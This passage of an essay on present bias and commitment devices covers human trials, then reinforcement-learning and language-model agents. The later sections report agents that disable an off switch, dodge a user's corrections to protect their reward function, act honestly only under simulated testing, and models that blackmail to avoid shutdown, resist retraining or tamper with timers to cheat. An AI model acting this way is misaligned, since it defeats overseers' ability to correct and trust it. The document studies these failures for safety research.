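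The researchers also tried to improve some members' foresight by showing them a graph of their past visits and telling them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members made more realistic forecasts, and the share who chose a contract to go more often fell by 8 percentage points, from about half. Someone who expects to miss the target sees the contract mainly as a way to lose $80. Carrera and colleagues show that even moderate uncertainty about how much trouble a task will be can make a contract unattractive, especially to people who think their present bias is strong. In one of their examples, where going to the gym isn't worth the trouble on at least one day in five, nobody who expects to have a β of 0.8 or more would want any penalty.

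The members had some awareness of their bias, since they valued each extra visit by their future selves at about $1.78 beyond any payment they expected to earn. The contract also raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among people who wanted it. But 35 percent of those who took up a contract missed the target. Using a model of the members' preferences, Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who took the 12-visit contract ended up $18.69 worse off by their own long-run standards. The doubts about who accepts such contracts don't depend on that model, and they also apply to other trials, particularly those in which people risk money that the researchers gave them. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 47 percent accepted penalties on money from the researchers, compared with 22 percent when the money was their own.

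### Getting out of it

Even a strong commitment device fails if the later self can avoid it. The drug disulfiram makes people ill when they drink alcohol. A drinker who takes a tablet in the morning has bound himself for the day, but he can skip the next morning's tablet.

In 1986, Fuller and colleagues published the largest controlled trial of disulfiram, with 605 patients. They put riboflavin in the tablets so that urine tests could show who was taking them, and found that 80 percent of patients weren't taking them as they should. Over the year, patients on disulfiram were no more likely to abstain than patients in the control groups. *A Novel ALDH2 Inhibitor for the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that 43 percent of the patients who kept to their tablets stayed abstinent, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Some of that gap probably reflects determination, because patients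 who badly want to stop drinking are also more likely to take the tablets.

The threat of illness itself does seem to deter drinking. *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, a meta-analysis, found that disulfiram beat other treatments when patients knew what they were taking, but did no better than a placebo in blinded trials. Patients on the placebo also had to consider that drinking might make them ill, so they had the same reason not to drink.

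One solution is to have someone else supervise the tablets. In *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1992), 126 patients took either disulfiram or vitamin C while a person they had nominated watched. Over six months, abstinent days rose by an average of 100 with disulfiram and 69 with vitamin C. Both groups were supervised, so the drug probably accounts for only the 31-day difference. In *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse*, Brewer and Streel (2025) call careful supervision crucial and cite research on the tricks some patients use to evade it. They also describe recent findings on supervised treatment as positive.

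Financial contracts also have ways out. The smokers in the Philippines knew the date of their six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass it by not smoking for a few days. This is one reason Giné and colleagues put more weight on the surprise test. In John's trial, 159 people signed up for the instalment account, but 45 of them never paid the opening deposit, which the bank came to collect a week later.

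A commitment that is easy to undo can still work. In Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan, employees agree to save part of their future pay rises. The plan increased savings even though employees could leave by filling in a single form. Perhaps they put off filling in the form for the same reason they had put off saving.

### Where devices have worked

The best-known success is a savings account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested in the Philippines. It blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and in 2006 the researchers reported that it raised savings by 81 percent on average. John repeated the test with an identical account and found almost the same monthly gain in pesos. But half of the clients in the 2006 study deposited nothing after the opening balance, and 6 of the 62 who had set a target amount reached it within a year.

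The table gives some of the similar figures John collected from other trials. "Kept to it" means different things in different rows, so only large differences between rows matter much.

| Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in fixed instalments | 27% | 45% | The penalty they chose |
| Saving up to a target amount | 28% | 10% | Savings stay locked |
| Passing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% | All deposits |
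| Attending a prepaid check-up for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% | The fee |
| Never going two weeks without a gym visit | 12% | 63% | A stake, $58 on average |
| Passing a test for alcohol | 32–49% | 63% | That day's payment |
| Meeting a daily target for data entry | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

The data-entry workers did best by far. In that experiment, published by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in 2015, workers chose their own targets but the employer fixed the penalty, so they could not set it too low. John notes that they chose conservative targets. They also faced the same choice repeatedly. According to Carrera and colleagues, it was only after this practice that the workers who accepted the contract tended to be those with signs of present bias.

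Schilbach's trial, published in 2019, offered low-income workers in India a choice between a guaranteed payment and one that depended on being sober at a daytime test. About a third chose the payment that depended on sobriety even when this meant giving up money, which is better evidence of real demand for commitment than accepting a free offer. The incentives made workers more sober during the day, but their total drinking hardly changed, so many of them seem to have moved their drinking to the evening.

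Newer trials suggest that mild commitment devices can work better than penalties. The phone users in the study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cut their use with limits they had set themselves. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues reported in 2021 that giving men in Malawi an appointment for an HIV test more than doubled the share who went. Most men who instead staked money on going lost it. But an appointment also serves as a reminder, so its success is weaker evidence about self-control than a penalty's success would be.

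### Resolving without a device

Some philosophers think a rational person shouldn't need ropes or penalties. In 1990, Edward McClennen argued for "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and then follows it because it is the plan, even if it would now choose differently starting afresh.

Suppose the agent in the penalty example knows its true β and can pay a friend 1 to lock the temptation away. It gains 5 by resisting, which leaves 4 after the fee. A resolute agent resists without the lock and keeps the full 5. Even at the moment of temptation, it is better off than the agent with the lock, because both resist but it has not paid the fee.

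The usual objection is that, with no lock in place, giving in would be better by 2.5 at that moment. McClennen replies that agents who stick to good plans do better over time, by their own standards, than agents who reopen every decision. This seems a good reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't explain how an agent that always does what it currently values most could become resolute. Such an agent could foresee the whole problem, agree with McClennen, and still give in.

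Accurate foresight can even make it harder to form a resolution. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if tonight you sincerely intend to drink a poison tomorrow that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before the time comes to drink, and you keep it even if you don't. If you foresee that you will then have no reason to drink the poison, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. An agent that is sure it will give in to temptation has similar difficulty resolving not to.

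Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A man who has resolved to stop smoking may sincerely think, at a party, that one cigarette won't matter. If he reconsiders his resolution there, he will probably reach the wrong answer, so the resolution works by keeping him from reconsidering. For Holton, weakness of will means revising a resolution too readily, so a person can be weak-willed even while doing what they currently judge best.

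So the smoker needs to be able to resist reconsidering, and to know when he should reconsider. Someone who has resolved to run every day should think again after breaking an ankle. Holton believes that holding out takes willpower, and that willpower tires with use like a muscle. The laboratory evidence that willpower tires has weakened since he wrote, because a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no effect, but his point about reconsidering doesn't depend on that evidence.

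Resolutions do seem to help somewhat. Norcross and colleagues found that 46 percent of people who had made a New Year's resolution said after six months that they had succeeded, compared with 4 percent of people who had similar goals but no resolution. These results are self-reported, and the people who made resolutions may have been readier to change. Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found a medium to large benefit from planning exactly when and how to act. But many of those tests involved getting around to a task, which is easier than refusing a drug.

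The psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation of willpower relies on present bias itself. People adopt personal rules, such as never drinking alone, and come to treat each choice as a precedent. Suppose the temptation in the example will come up ten times. Resisting today is worth −2.5 on its own. Resisting on a later occasion is worth 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5 from today's point of view. If the person believes that today's choice will determine all ten, resisting is worth −2.5 + 9 × 2.5 = 20, and present bias no longer prevents it.

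Heyman's advice to judge a whole series of drinks rests on similar arithmetic. Ainslie adds that tonight's drink might affect the others because a person who breaks the rule tonight will trust himself less tomorrow. The link doesn't have to be certain. In the example, resisting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of resisting on each later occasion by more than about 11 percentage points. Kirby and Guastello found some experimental support for the general idea in 2001, when students were more willing to wait for a larger reward if they were choosing for a whole series of occasions.

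Personal rules are fragile, and foresight can make them more so. If the person knows which occasion will be the last, he can foresee giving in then, which removes his reason to resist on the occasion before it, and so on back to today, as in the models of O'Donoghue and Rabin. He may also find exceptions. If he can tell himself that his birthday doesn't count, drinking that day sets no precedent, and resisting is again worth −2.5. Ainslie thinks people guard against this by making their rules strict, sometimes so strict that they become compulsive.

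Whether the rule works also depends on the person's record of keeping it. A smoker who has broken his rule three times has good evidence that resisting tonight won't do much to change what he does later. If he thinks resisting tonight raises his chance of holding out on each of the nine later occasions by only 5 percentage points, resisting is worth about −1.4, and he smokes. His estimate may well be right, but a smoker with a more optimistic one would have held out.

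## Planning and reinforcement-learning agents

The argument about Gandhi describes a planner, which has an explicit goal and chooses actions by predicting their results. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to repeat those that brought more reward. Both can fail in ways that resemble human failures, though often for different reasons.

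### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small puzzles for reinforcement learners. In one, the agent moves around a grid and loses 1 point for each move. It gains 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the game, and 5 for reaching a flask of whisky on the way. Reinforcement learners usually make some moves at random, to discover things they would otherwise never try. This agent makes 20 percent of its moves at random before it drinks the whisky and 90 percent afterward, so drinking makes it take far longer to reach the gold.

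Leike and colleagues trained a program called Rainbow on the puzzle with two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. It drank the whisky with Q-learning but learned to walk around the flask with Sarsa. Both rules value a move by adding the reward it brings to the value of the position it leads to. Q-learning values that position as if the agent will make the best possible move from there, while Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes next.

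Suppose the way around the whisky takes 6 moves, the way through it takes 4 if the agent walks straight, and a drunk agent needs 30 on average. Leaving aside discounting and the sober agent's random moves, the two rules give these values:

| Rule | Around the whisky | Through the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 50 − 6 = 44 | 55 − 4 = 51 |
| Sarsa | 50 − 6 = 44 | 55 − 30 = 25 |

Q-learning makes the ignorant agent's mistake, even though it has often been drunk by the end of training. A planner that knew what the whisky does would refuse it, because drinking lowers the expected return from 44 to 25. The planner would accept a weaker drink that let it reach the gold in fewer than 11 moves, making the same kind of trade-off as Becker and Murphy's addict.

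After drinking the whisky, the agent still values the gold at 50 and may know the best move at every step, but it usually moves at random. Its preferences haven't changed, so this is closer to Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode than to preference corruption.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) repeated the test on a smaller grid, where drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold. A version of Sarsa that learned from the moves it actually made avoided the whisky, while a version that learned from the moves it had intended to make drank it, as Q-learning did. Both versions learn about the policy they are following, so the result contradicts Leike and colleagues' view that what matters is whether an algorithm learns about that policy or about the best policy it could follow. Evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole policies and favours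 those that get the most reward, also avoided the whisky.

In another puzzle, the agent has to cross a tile where a supervisor stops it half the time, but it can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the off switch. The two algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to press the button, which is unwelcome, while the two that drank it did not. The whisky and the supervisor both replace the agent's chosen moves with other moves, so an algorithm that learns to avoid one kind of interference will tend to avoid the other. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by having the algorithm treat the whisky's effect, but not the supervisor's, as part of how the world works.

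None of these learners foresaw the whisky's effect before first drinking it. Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky by drinking it many times. After each game, the experimenters returned it to the start, sober but with everything it had learned, a reset that people who try a drug don't get.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, later gave the puzzle to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had been trained on it. The whisky was described as an "item" worth 5 points, with no mention of its effect. Both models took it every time and scored about 1 point a game. When Gallego let them review three games and write themselves new instructions, both began to avoid it and scored 43 or 44, even when they had only their moves, results and rewards to go on. They had drunk the whisky because nobody had told them what it did and they had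 no forecast of its effect. A planner could make the same mistake the first time it considers a change to itself, if it has no data on how it behaves afterwards.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that four language models nearly solved the puzzle, with average scores between 43.8 and 47.9. But an agent that avoids the whisky can score only about 45, so GPT-5-mini, the top scorer, must often have drunk it and still reached the gold quickly. In the original puzzle, the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate so that nine in ten of its moves are random, which would make this very hard. Language models have no exploration rate to raise, so the whisky may have had no effect on them. If so, drinking it was harmless, and these scores are little evidence of whether the models can avoid damaging themselves.

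### Which agents protect their reward

Changing an agent's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward it gets, is much closer to giving Gandhi the pill. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* studies such changes in a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area, but at first they mistakenly reward it for bringing rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two switches that let the agent change its rewards for rocks and diamonds.

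A standard reinforcement learner tries to maximise the total reward it will receive. Like the hedonistic agent, it counts each future reward by whatever reward function it will have by then. Its best strategy is therefore to set both switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn a reward, and then collect everything. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fixing this by having the agent score every future state by its present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing from setting the switches to make its future rewards easier to earn.

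To protect its reward function, an agent must both score the future this way and account for how a change to that function would affect its later behaviour. The table shows what happens in the grid.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Changes it | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and considers later changes to it | Protects it by avoiding the user and the switches | Rocks |
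| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes to it | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The second agent is the realistic agent under another name. It predicts that if it meets the user, it will stop gathering rocks and perhaps even clear them out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it takes a detour to avoid the user. The third agent is the ignorant agent. It plans as though it will keep gathering rocks whatever happens to its reward function, so it sees no reason to take a detour, meets the user on its way, and starts gathering diamonds.

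In this case, the designers would prefer the agent that fails to protect its goal, but they would prefer the one that protects it if they were more worried about accidental damage to a correct reward function. The choice of algorithm may unintentionally determine which kind of agent they get, because some versions of Sarsa seem to account for later changes naturally, while Q-learning seemingly does not.

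Like the theorem, these results assume that the change brings the agent nothing else it wants. This assumption can fail if, for example, other agents can read its reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

A different design avoids the conflict between protecting a goal and accepting corrections. The agent's goal is to do whatever the user really wants, and it treats the user's corrections as evidence about that. If it considers this evidence reliable, it will visit the user as soon as it can, because it expects the corrections to improve its estimate of the goal. But it could still go wrong if its designers have misjudged how the corrections relate to the user's wishes, or if it has such a strong incentive to learn those wishes that it interrogates the user by force.

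### Why some learners never make the comparison

To protect its reward function, an agent has to predict a future in which the function has changed and score that future by its present function. Many reinforcement learners are model-free, so they can't make that prediction. Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that the distinction between model-free and model-based agents can be unclear, because a model-free agent may build something like a model of the world to estimate rewards well.

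A purely model-free learner stores a value for each act but doesn't predict what the act leads to, so it can't judge the consequences by its present goal. Suppose ordinary play is worth a total of 6 to it, as it was to the chess agent, and one square on its grid permanently changes its reward function so that life afterwards is worth 10. If the learner can repeat the game from the start, the stored value of stepping on the square will rise towards 10, because all the rewards it receives afterwards come from the changed function. The learner then acts like the hedonistic chess agent, although it never decided to judge the future by its future standards. If it can't repeat the game, a single random move onto the square will still change its reward function permanently.

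Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) make the same contrast with a human example in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a brain implant that produces constant ecstasy, has no side effects, and switches off for long enough each day for its owner to eat and stay healthy. Someone who judged the implant by their present goals would refuse it, because it would make them stop pursuing those goals, but someone who added up all the future pleasure would accept it.

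Herd and colleagues don't think an accurate forecast would necessarily protect people from the implant. People have often found new pleasures worth having, so the idea of a new pleasure has itself become attractive. Someone could therefore predict life with the implant correctly and still be drawn to it by their present motives. A planner that learned its goals by association, as people do, could have the same weakness.

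Building only planners with fixed goals would avoid this problem, but planning takes far more computing power than looking up a stored value. Herd and colleagues think that even a very powerful machine will need quick, model-free estimates to decide which lines of thought to pursue. They suggest letting these estimates guide the machine's thinking but requiring it to make a full prediction before it acts, especially before it changes its own motives.

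This would help with a machine that resembles the smoker who lights a cigarette before thinking about it. It might help less with one that resembles an addict planning how to get a drug, because the quick estimates would still influence which consequences the machine considers. Its predictions could then be accurate but leave out the consequence that would have changed its decision.

### Guarding against one change can invite another

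Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a machine's goals can change, two gradual and two deliberate.

| Kind of change | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning gives new things a value of their own | Someone who hated drugs comes to like them |
| Representation drift | The goal stays the same, but the agent comes to understand it differently | Someone who protects pets decides that cows are pets too |
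| Motivation hacking | The agent edits its motives to make them easier to satisfy | Someone gets the ecstasy implant |
| Representation hacking | The agent alters what it perceives or believes, so that its goals seem to be achieved | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

Writing the goal into a machine's code, so that nothing else acquires value by association, can prevent motivation drift, but Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift more dangerous. A machine with the fixed goal of making people happy might behave well for years, learn more about happiness, and conclude that the best way to produce it is to force everyone to take heroin.

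People have some protection against this because their values spread. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it and later loses their faith. This person may well keep helping, because by then they care about it directly. But the same process causes motivation drift, so a design that prevents the drift also removes the protection. Letting values spread also makes hacking more likely, since a machine that values rabbits may come to value anything sufficiently like a rabbit.

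The argument is plausible, but Herd and colleagues base it on how brains seem to learn and don't measure the trade-off in any machine. They also compare two extremes, though a designer might instead let values spread slowly, or have the machine check its interpretation with people before acting on it. Herd and colleagues think such checks are worth having but point out that the machine could also come to misinterpret the instruction to check.

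### Machines that abandon their plans

A designer can give a machine inconsistent discounting without meaning to. Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, giving full weight to outcomes inside that window and none to those beyond it. The window moves forward each turn, so an outcome that counted for nothing on one move can count in full on the next. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids this problem by giving its agent a fixed lifetime. The window then always ends at the same time, so no new outcomes enter it and the agent keeps to its plans.

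Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving window gets nothing. The agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. An agent that looks only at today and tomorrow always finds that tomorrow's prize is bigger, so it waits forever. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 collects the prize on the third day. From the first day, it values that prize at 0.81 × 3/4, or about 0.61, which is more than it values the prize on any other day.

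The agent that waits forever is naive. If it could predict its own behaviour, it would wait today only if it expected to take the prize tomorrow. Otherwise it would take the prize today, so it would have it by the second day. Foresight helps here, as it does with O'Donoghue and Rabin's unpleasant tasks.

Lattimore and Hutter think that serious problems of this kind are rare in game-playing programs, probably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that an agent whose discounting is almost consistent loses little, so rounding errors shouldn't matter much. An agent with a strong bias, or one that works on open-ended tasks where it can always put something off, has no such guarantee.

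### Rewriting as a commitment device

An agent that can rewrite itself can correct inconsistent discounting in a way that people can't. It can record the weight it gives today to each future date and use those weights from then on. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, this makes its plans stable whatever the weights are. The agent doesn't need to penalize or restrict its later choices, because its later self will agree with the plan. It can still change its actions in response to new information, because only the weights are fixed.

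But the agent also makes any flaw in today's weights permanent. Suppose the agent with the two-day window rewrites itself this way on the first day. It gives full weight to the first two days and none to any later day, so it collects the prize on the second day and gets 2/3 instead of nothing. From the third day on, it values nothing. It would ignore a much larger prize on the fourth day because that day was outside its window when it rewrote itself.

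An agent with present bias does better. If β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, today has a weight of 1 and every later day has a weight of 0.5. Once the agent has fixed these weights, it treats all later days equally, so it has no bias from tomorrow on. Today still counts double, though, so the agent may drink tonight and rewrite itself so that it will stay sober from tomorrow.

If the weights fall more gradually, the bias lasts longer. An agent that fixes weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the first four days will still value the second day 1.5 times as much as the third when the second day comes. It would do better to rewrite itself long before a temptation than shortly before it, because its weights for neighbouring dates are closer to equal when both dates are far away.

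The agent also has to know that it needs the remedy. A naive agent sees no need for it, so it won't rewrite itself if doing so has any downside. A machine that has locked in a bad set of weights may also resist when its designers try to change them, for the same reason that the rock-gathering agent avoids the user.

### Copies, backups and proofs

A software agent can also protect itself by first making a change to a copy, watching what the copy does, and judging the results by its own unchanged values. The patient on painkillers would make a much better decision if she could watch a copy of herself live with the craving for six months.

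A test can miss rare or slow failures. If the changed copy does something terrible once in 10,000 decisions, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test decisions without doing it. A 100-step test would also miss the collapse after 917 steps in Tětek and colleagues' example.

The copy may also behave differently outside the test. In one of Leike and colleagues' puzzles, the agent had to cross lava by a bridge, and the experimenters moved the edges of the lava by one cell after training. The two algorithms they tested averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and sometimes steered the agent straight into the lava.

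Langlois and Everitt showed that training can produce an agent that behaves well only when it is being tested. In their experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat on the real task. The experiment didn't involve an agent testing a change on a copy, but a changed copy could have learned the same behavior, particularly if the change came from training that rewarded passing such tests.

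Backups have a different weakness because somebody has to decide to restore them. Once the chess agent has rewritten its goal, it is perfectly satisfied and has no reason to restore the old one. It could schedule an automatic restoration for a week after the change, but the changed agent might cancel it, just as a drinker can skip the next disulfiram tablet. It would be safer to have an outside party control the restoration. Even then, restoring a backup brings back the agent's old values but doesn't undo what it did in the meantime, and it erases anything useful the agent has learned since the backup was made.

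The most ambitious safeguard is for an agent to change itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. This approach faces the logical limits that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, and a successor may also be too complex to predict. An agent usually wants its successor to find better actions than it could find itself, so it can't check all of those actions in advance.

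An agent may not have to predict its successor's actions in detail, just as a chess program can have good reason to expect a stronger program to win without knowing how. It might instead try to prove only that its successor will score outcomes by the same utility function. This could be feasible if the function is a few lines of code, but much harder if the agent's goal is spread across billions of learned numbers. Such a proof also might not rule out representation drift, because the successor could keep exactly the same function and come to understand the world differently, as in the example of the machine that hands out heroin.

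## Language models and agents built on them

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks the way they want. Whatever values it has lie in its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes. Developers change the weights through training, and the model usually has no say. Even if it correctly predicted that next month's training would make it less honest, and objected based on its present values, the training would still go ahead.

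The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover changes made by training, because it assumes that an agent's values change only through its own choices. So if training makes a model's values worse, that is no evidence that the model's foresight failed. Some models have nevertheless acted during training to keep their existing values. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) mentions one, Claude 3 Opus.

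A model's own actions matter more once developers build an agent on it, a program that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Such an agent may save notes to read later, rewrite its own instructions, or produce data to train its next version. Even within a single task, its earlier actions influence its later ones because they stay in its context, the text it reads before each new step. In these cases it makes sense to ask whether the agent foresaw how its actions would change it.

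### How far a trained change reaches

Developers who impose a change also need foresight, and theirs is often poor. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct one fault in its Claude models. The researchers placed the models in fictional scenarios where they could protect a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrongful act in 22 percent of tests.

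Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also gave its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

Training worked even better with examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. They also improved the model's conduct in a separate audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

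Kutasov and colleagues think the fault arose because earlier training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave, including science fiction. Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Similar training on the constitution kept its effect when the researchers added reinforcement learning.

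Training can also change a model less deeply than it appears to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summary is more pessimistic than the one in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible because some training data generalizes well, and developers have had to find out which by experiment.

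Developers often train a model to imitate answers written by another model, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing answers that show an unwanted trait often fails to keep the new model from acquiring it. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that was prone to confusion about the date and to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For each fault, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the prompts didn't cure the fault, but having a different teacher answer them did. They still don't know which features of the data carry such traits.

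In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Anyone forecasting the effects of a training run therefore has to consider much more than the subject of the training examples.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for making such forecasts before training. On one dataset with a hidden effect, searches for suspicious words or meanings found no risk. The new method predicted that the model would show the behaviour 23 percent of the time, and after training the model showed it 63 percent of the time. The forecast got the direction of the change right but underestimated its size, much as a patient may expect a craving but underestimate its strength. On one model, the forecast took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for the training itself.

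An outside method produced this forecast, but a model might learn to make one about itself. In one step of *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model reads a whole dataset and predicts how training on it would change another model's behavior, even on unrelated prompts. If a model could accurately make this prediction about its own next training run, it would have the information Gandhi has about the pill, but it would still need some way to refuse the training.

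### Predicting oneself, before a change and after it

To foresee a change in its values, a model has to predict how it will behave afterwards. Most experiments test whether a model can predict how it behaves now, which is easier.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even or whether they would choose the short-term option in a dilemma. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Without training on this task, their predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose from 33 to 49 percent on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

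The researchers then checked whether the models knew anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. They trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. They also changed a model's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it anything about the result, and its predictions shifted to match its new behaviour.

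That result is striking, but it concerns self-knowledge after a change. Gandhi needs to predict the pill's effects before he swallows it, because correctly reporting his murderous urges an hour later is too late. The same limit applies to another 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as bold, although the training data never described them that way. In both experiments, the researchers imposed the change and didn't ask the models beforehand what it would do to them.

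Even the claim about present self-knowledge is in dispute. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder's models showed strong signs of it only after being trained for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and describes a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. It attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of how it reaches its answers.

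*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests, from a small experiment, that a model may need little more than learned associations to predict its own answers. An open model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to answer 500 questions with randomly chosen words. It then got better at saying what its first or second word would be, without having practised such questions. Since it could answer only with one of 50 trained words, it may simply have linked each prompt to the word that went with it.

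The most thorough test so far gave much weaker results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine sets of tests. These covered behaviours such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, or breaking a company's rules. The models then predicted how often they would do each thing in various conditions. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and behaviour, where 1 means the model ranked the conditions perfectly and 0 means its forecast was no use.

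| What the predictor sees | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when a different model reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |

The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour. The models also forecast harmful behaviour at rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

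Some of these failures are weak evidence about self-knowledge. The same subjects are hard for most models, so a model's exam results contained almost nothing particular to it that it could have predicted. In the longer tasks, a model had to predict a whole interaction from the opening situation alone. But models differed greatly in whether they broke company rules, and they predicted their own behavior poorly there too. Binder and colleagues also did not get good self-prediction on harder tasks, such as writing a story, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

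Experienced payday borrowers forecast their next loan well, probably because they remember earlier ones. Most models have no memory of what they did for other users. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their past behaviour, an outside model still made better use of it. Training a model on its own record helped it predict the behaviour in the record, but also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. The ignorant agent in the theorem makes a similar error when it forecasts its later actions from its current policy.

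One could instead train a model to report changes that have already happened. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adapters, small sets of extra weights, that make a retrained model answer questions about how its behaviour has changed. For example, the model might correctly report that it now agrees more readily with users' opinions. Earlier researchers gave these adapters a second stage of training because the models were reporting changes that hadn't occurred. An accurate adapter would help developers notice corruption and perhaps reverse it, but the model would still lack a forecast when refusing could make a difference.

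### Acting on a stated judgement

A perfect forecast would help a model only if the model acted on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked it afterwards whether it had acted as the user intended, o3 answered no all ten times.

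o3 seems to resemble a smoker who disapproves of smoking, but it may have known what the user wanted without wanting it too. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a high score, and the model can still learn to describe cheating correctly. If so, o3 judged correctly what the user wanted but didn't act on that judgement. The training that produced this behaviour was imposed on o3 from outside.

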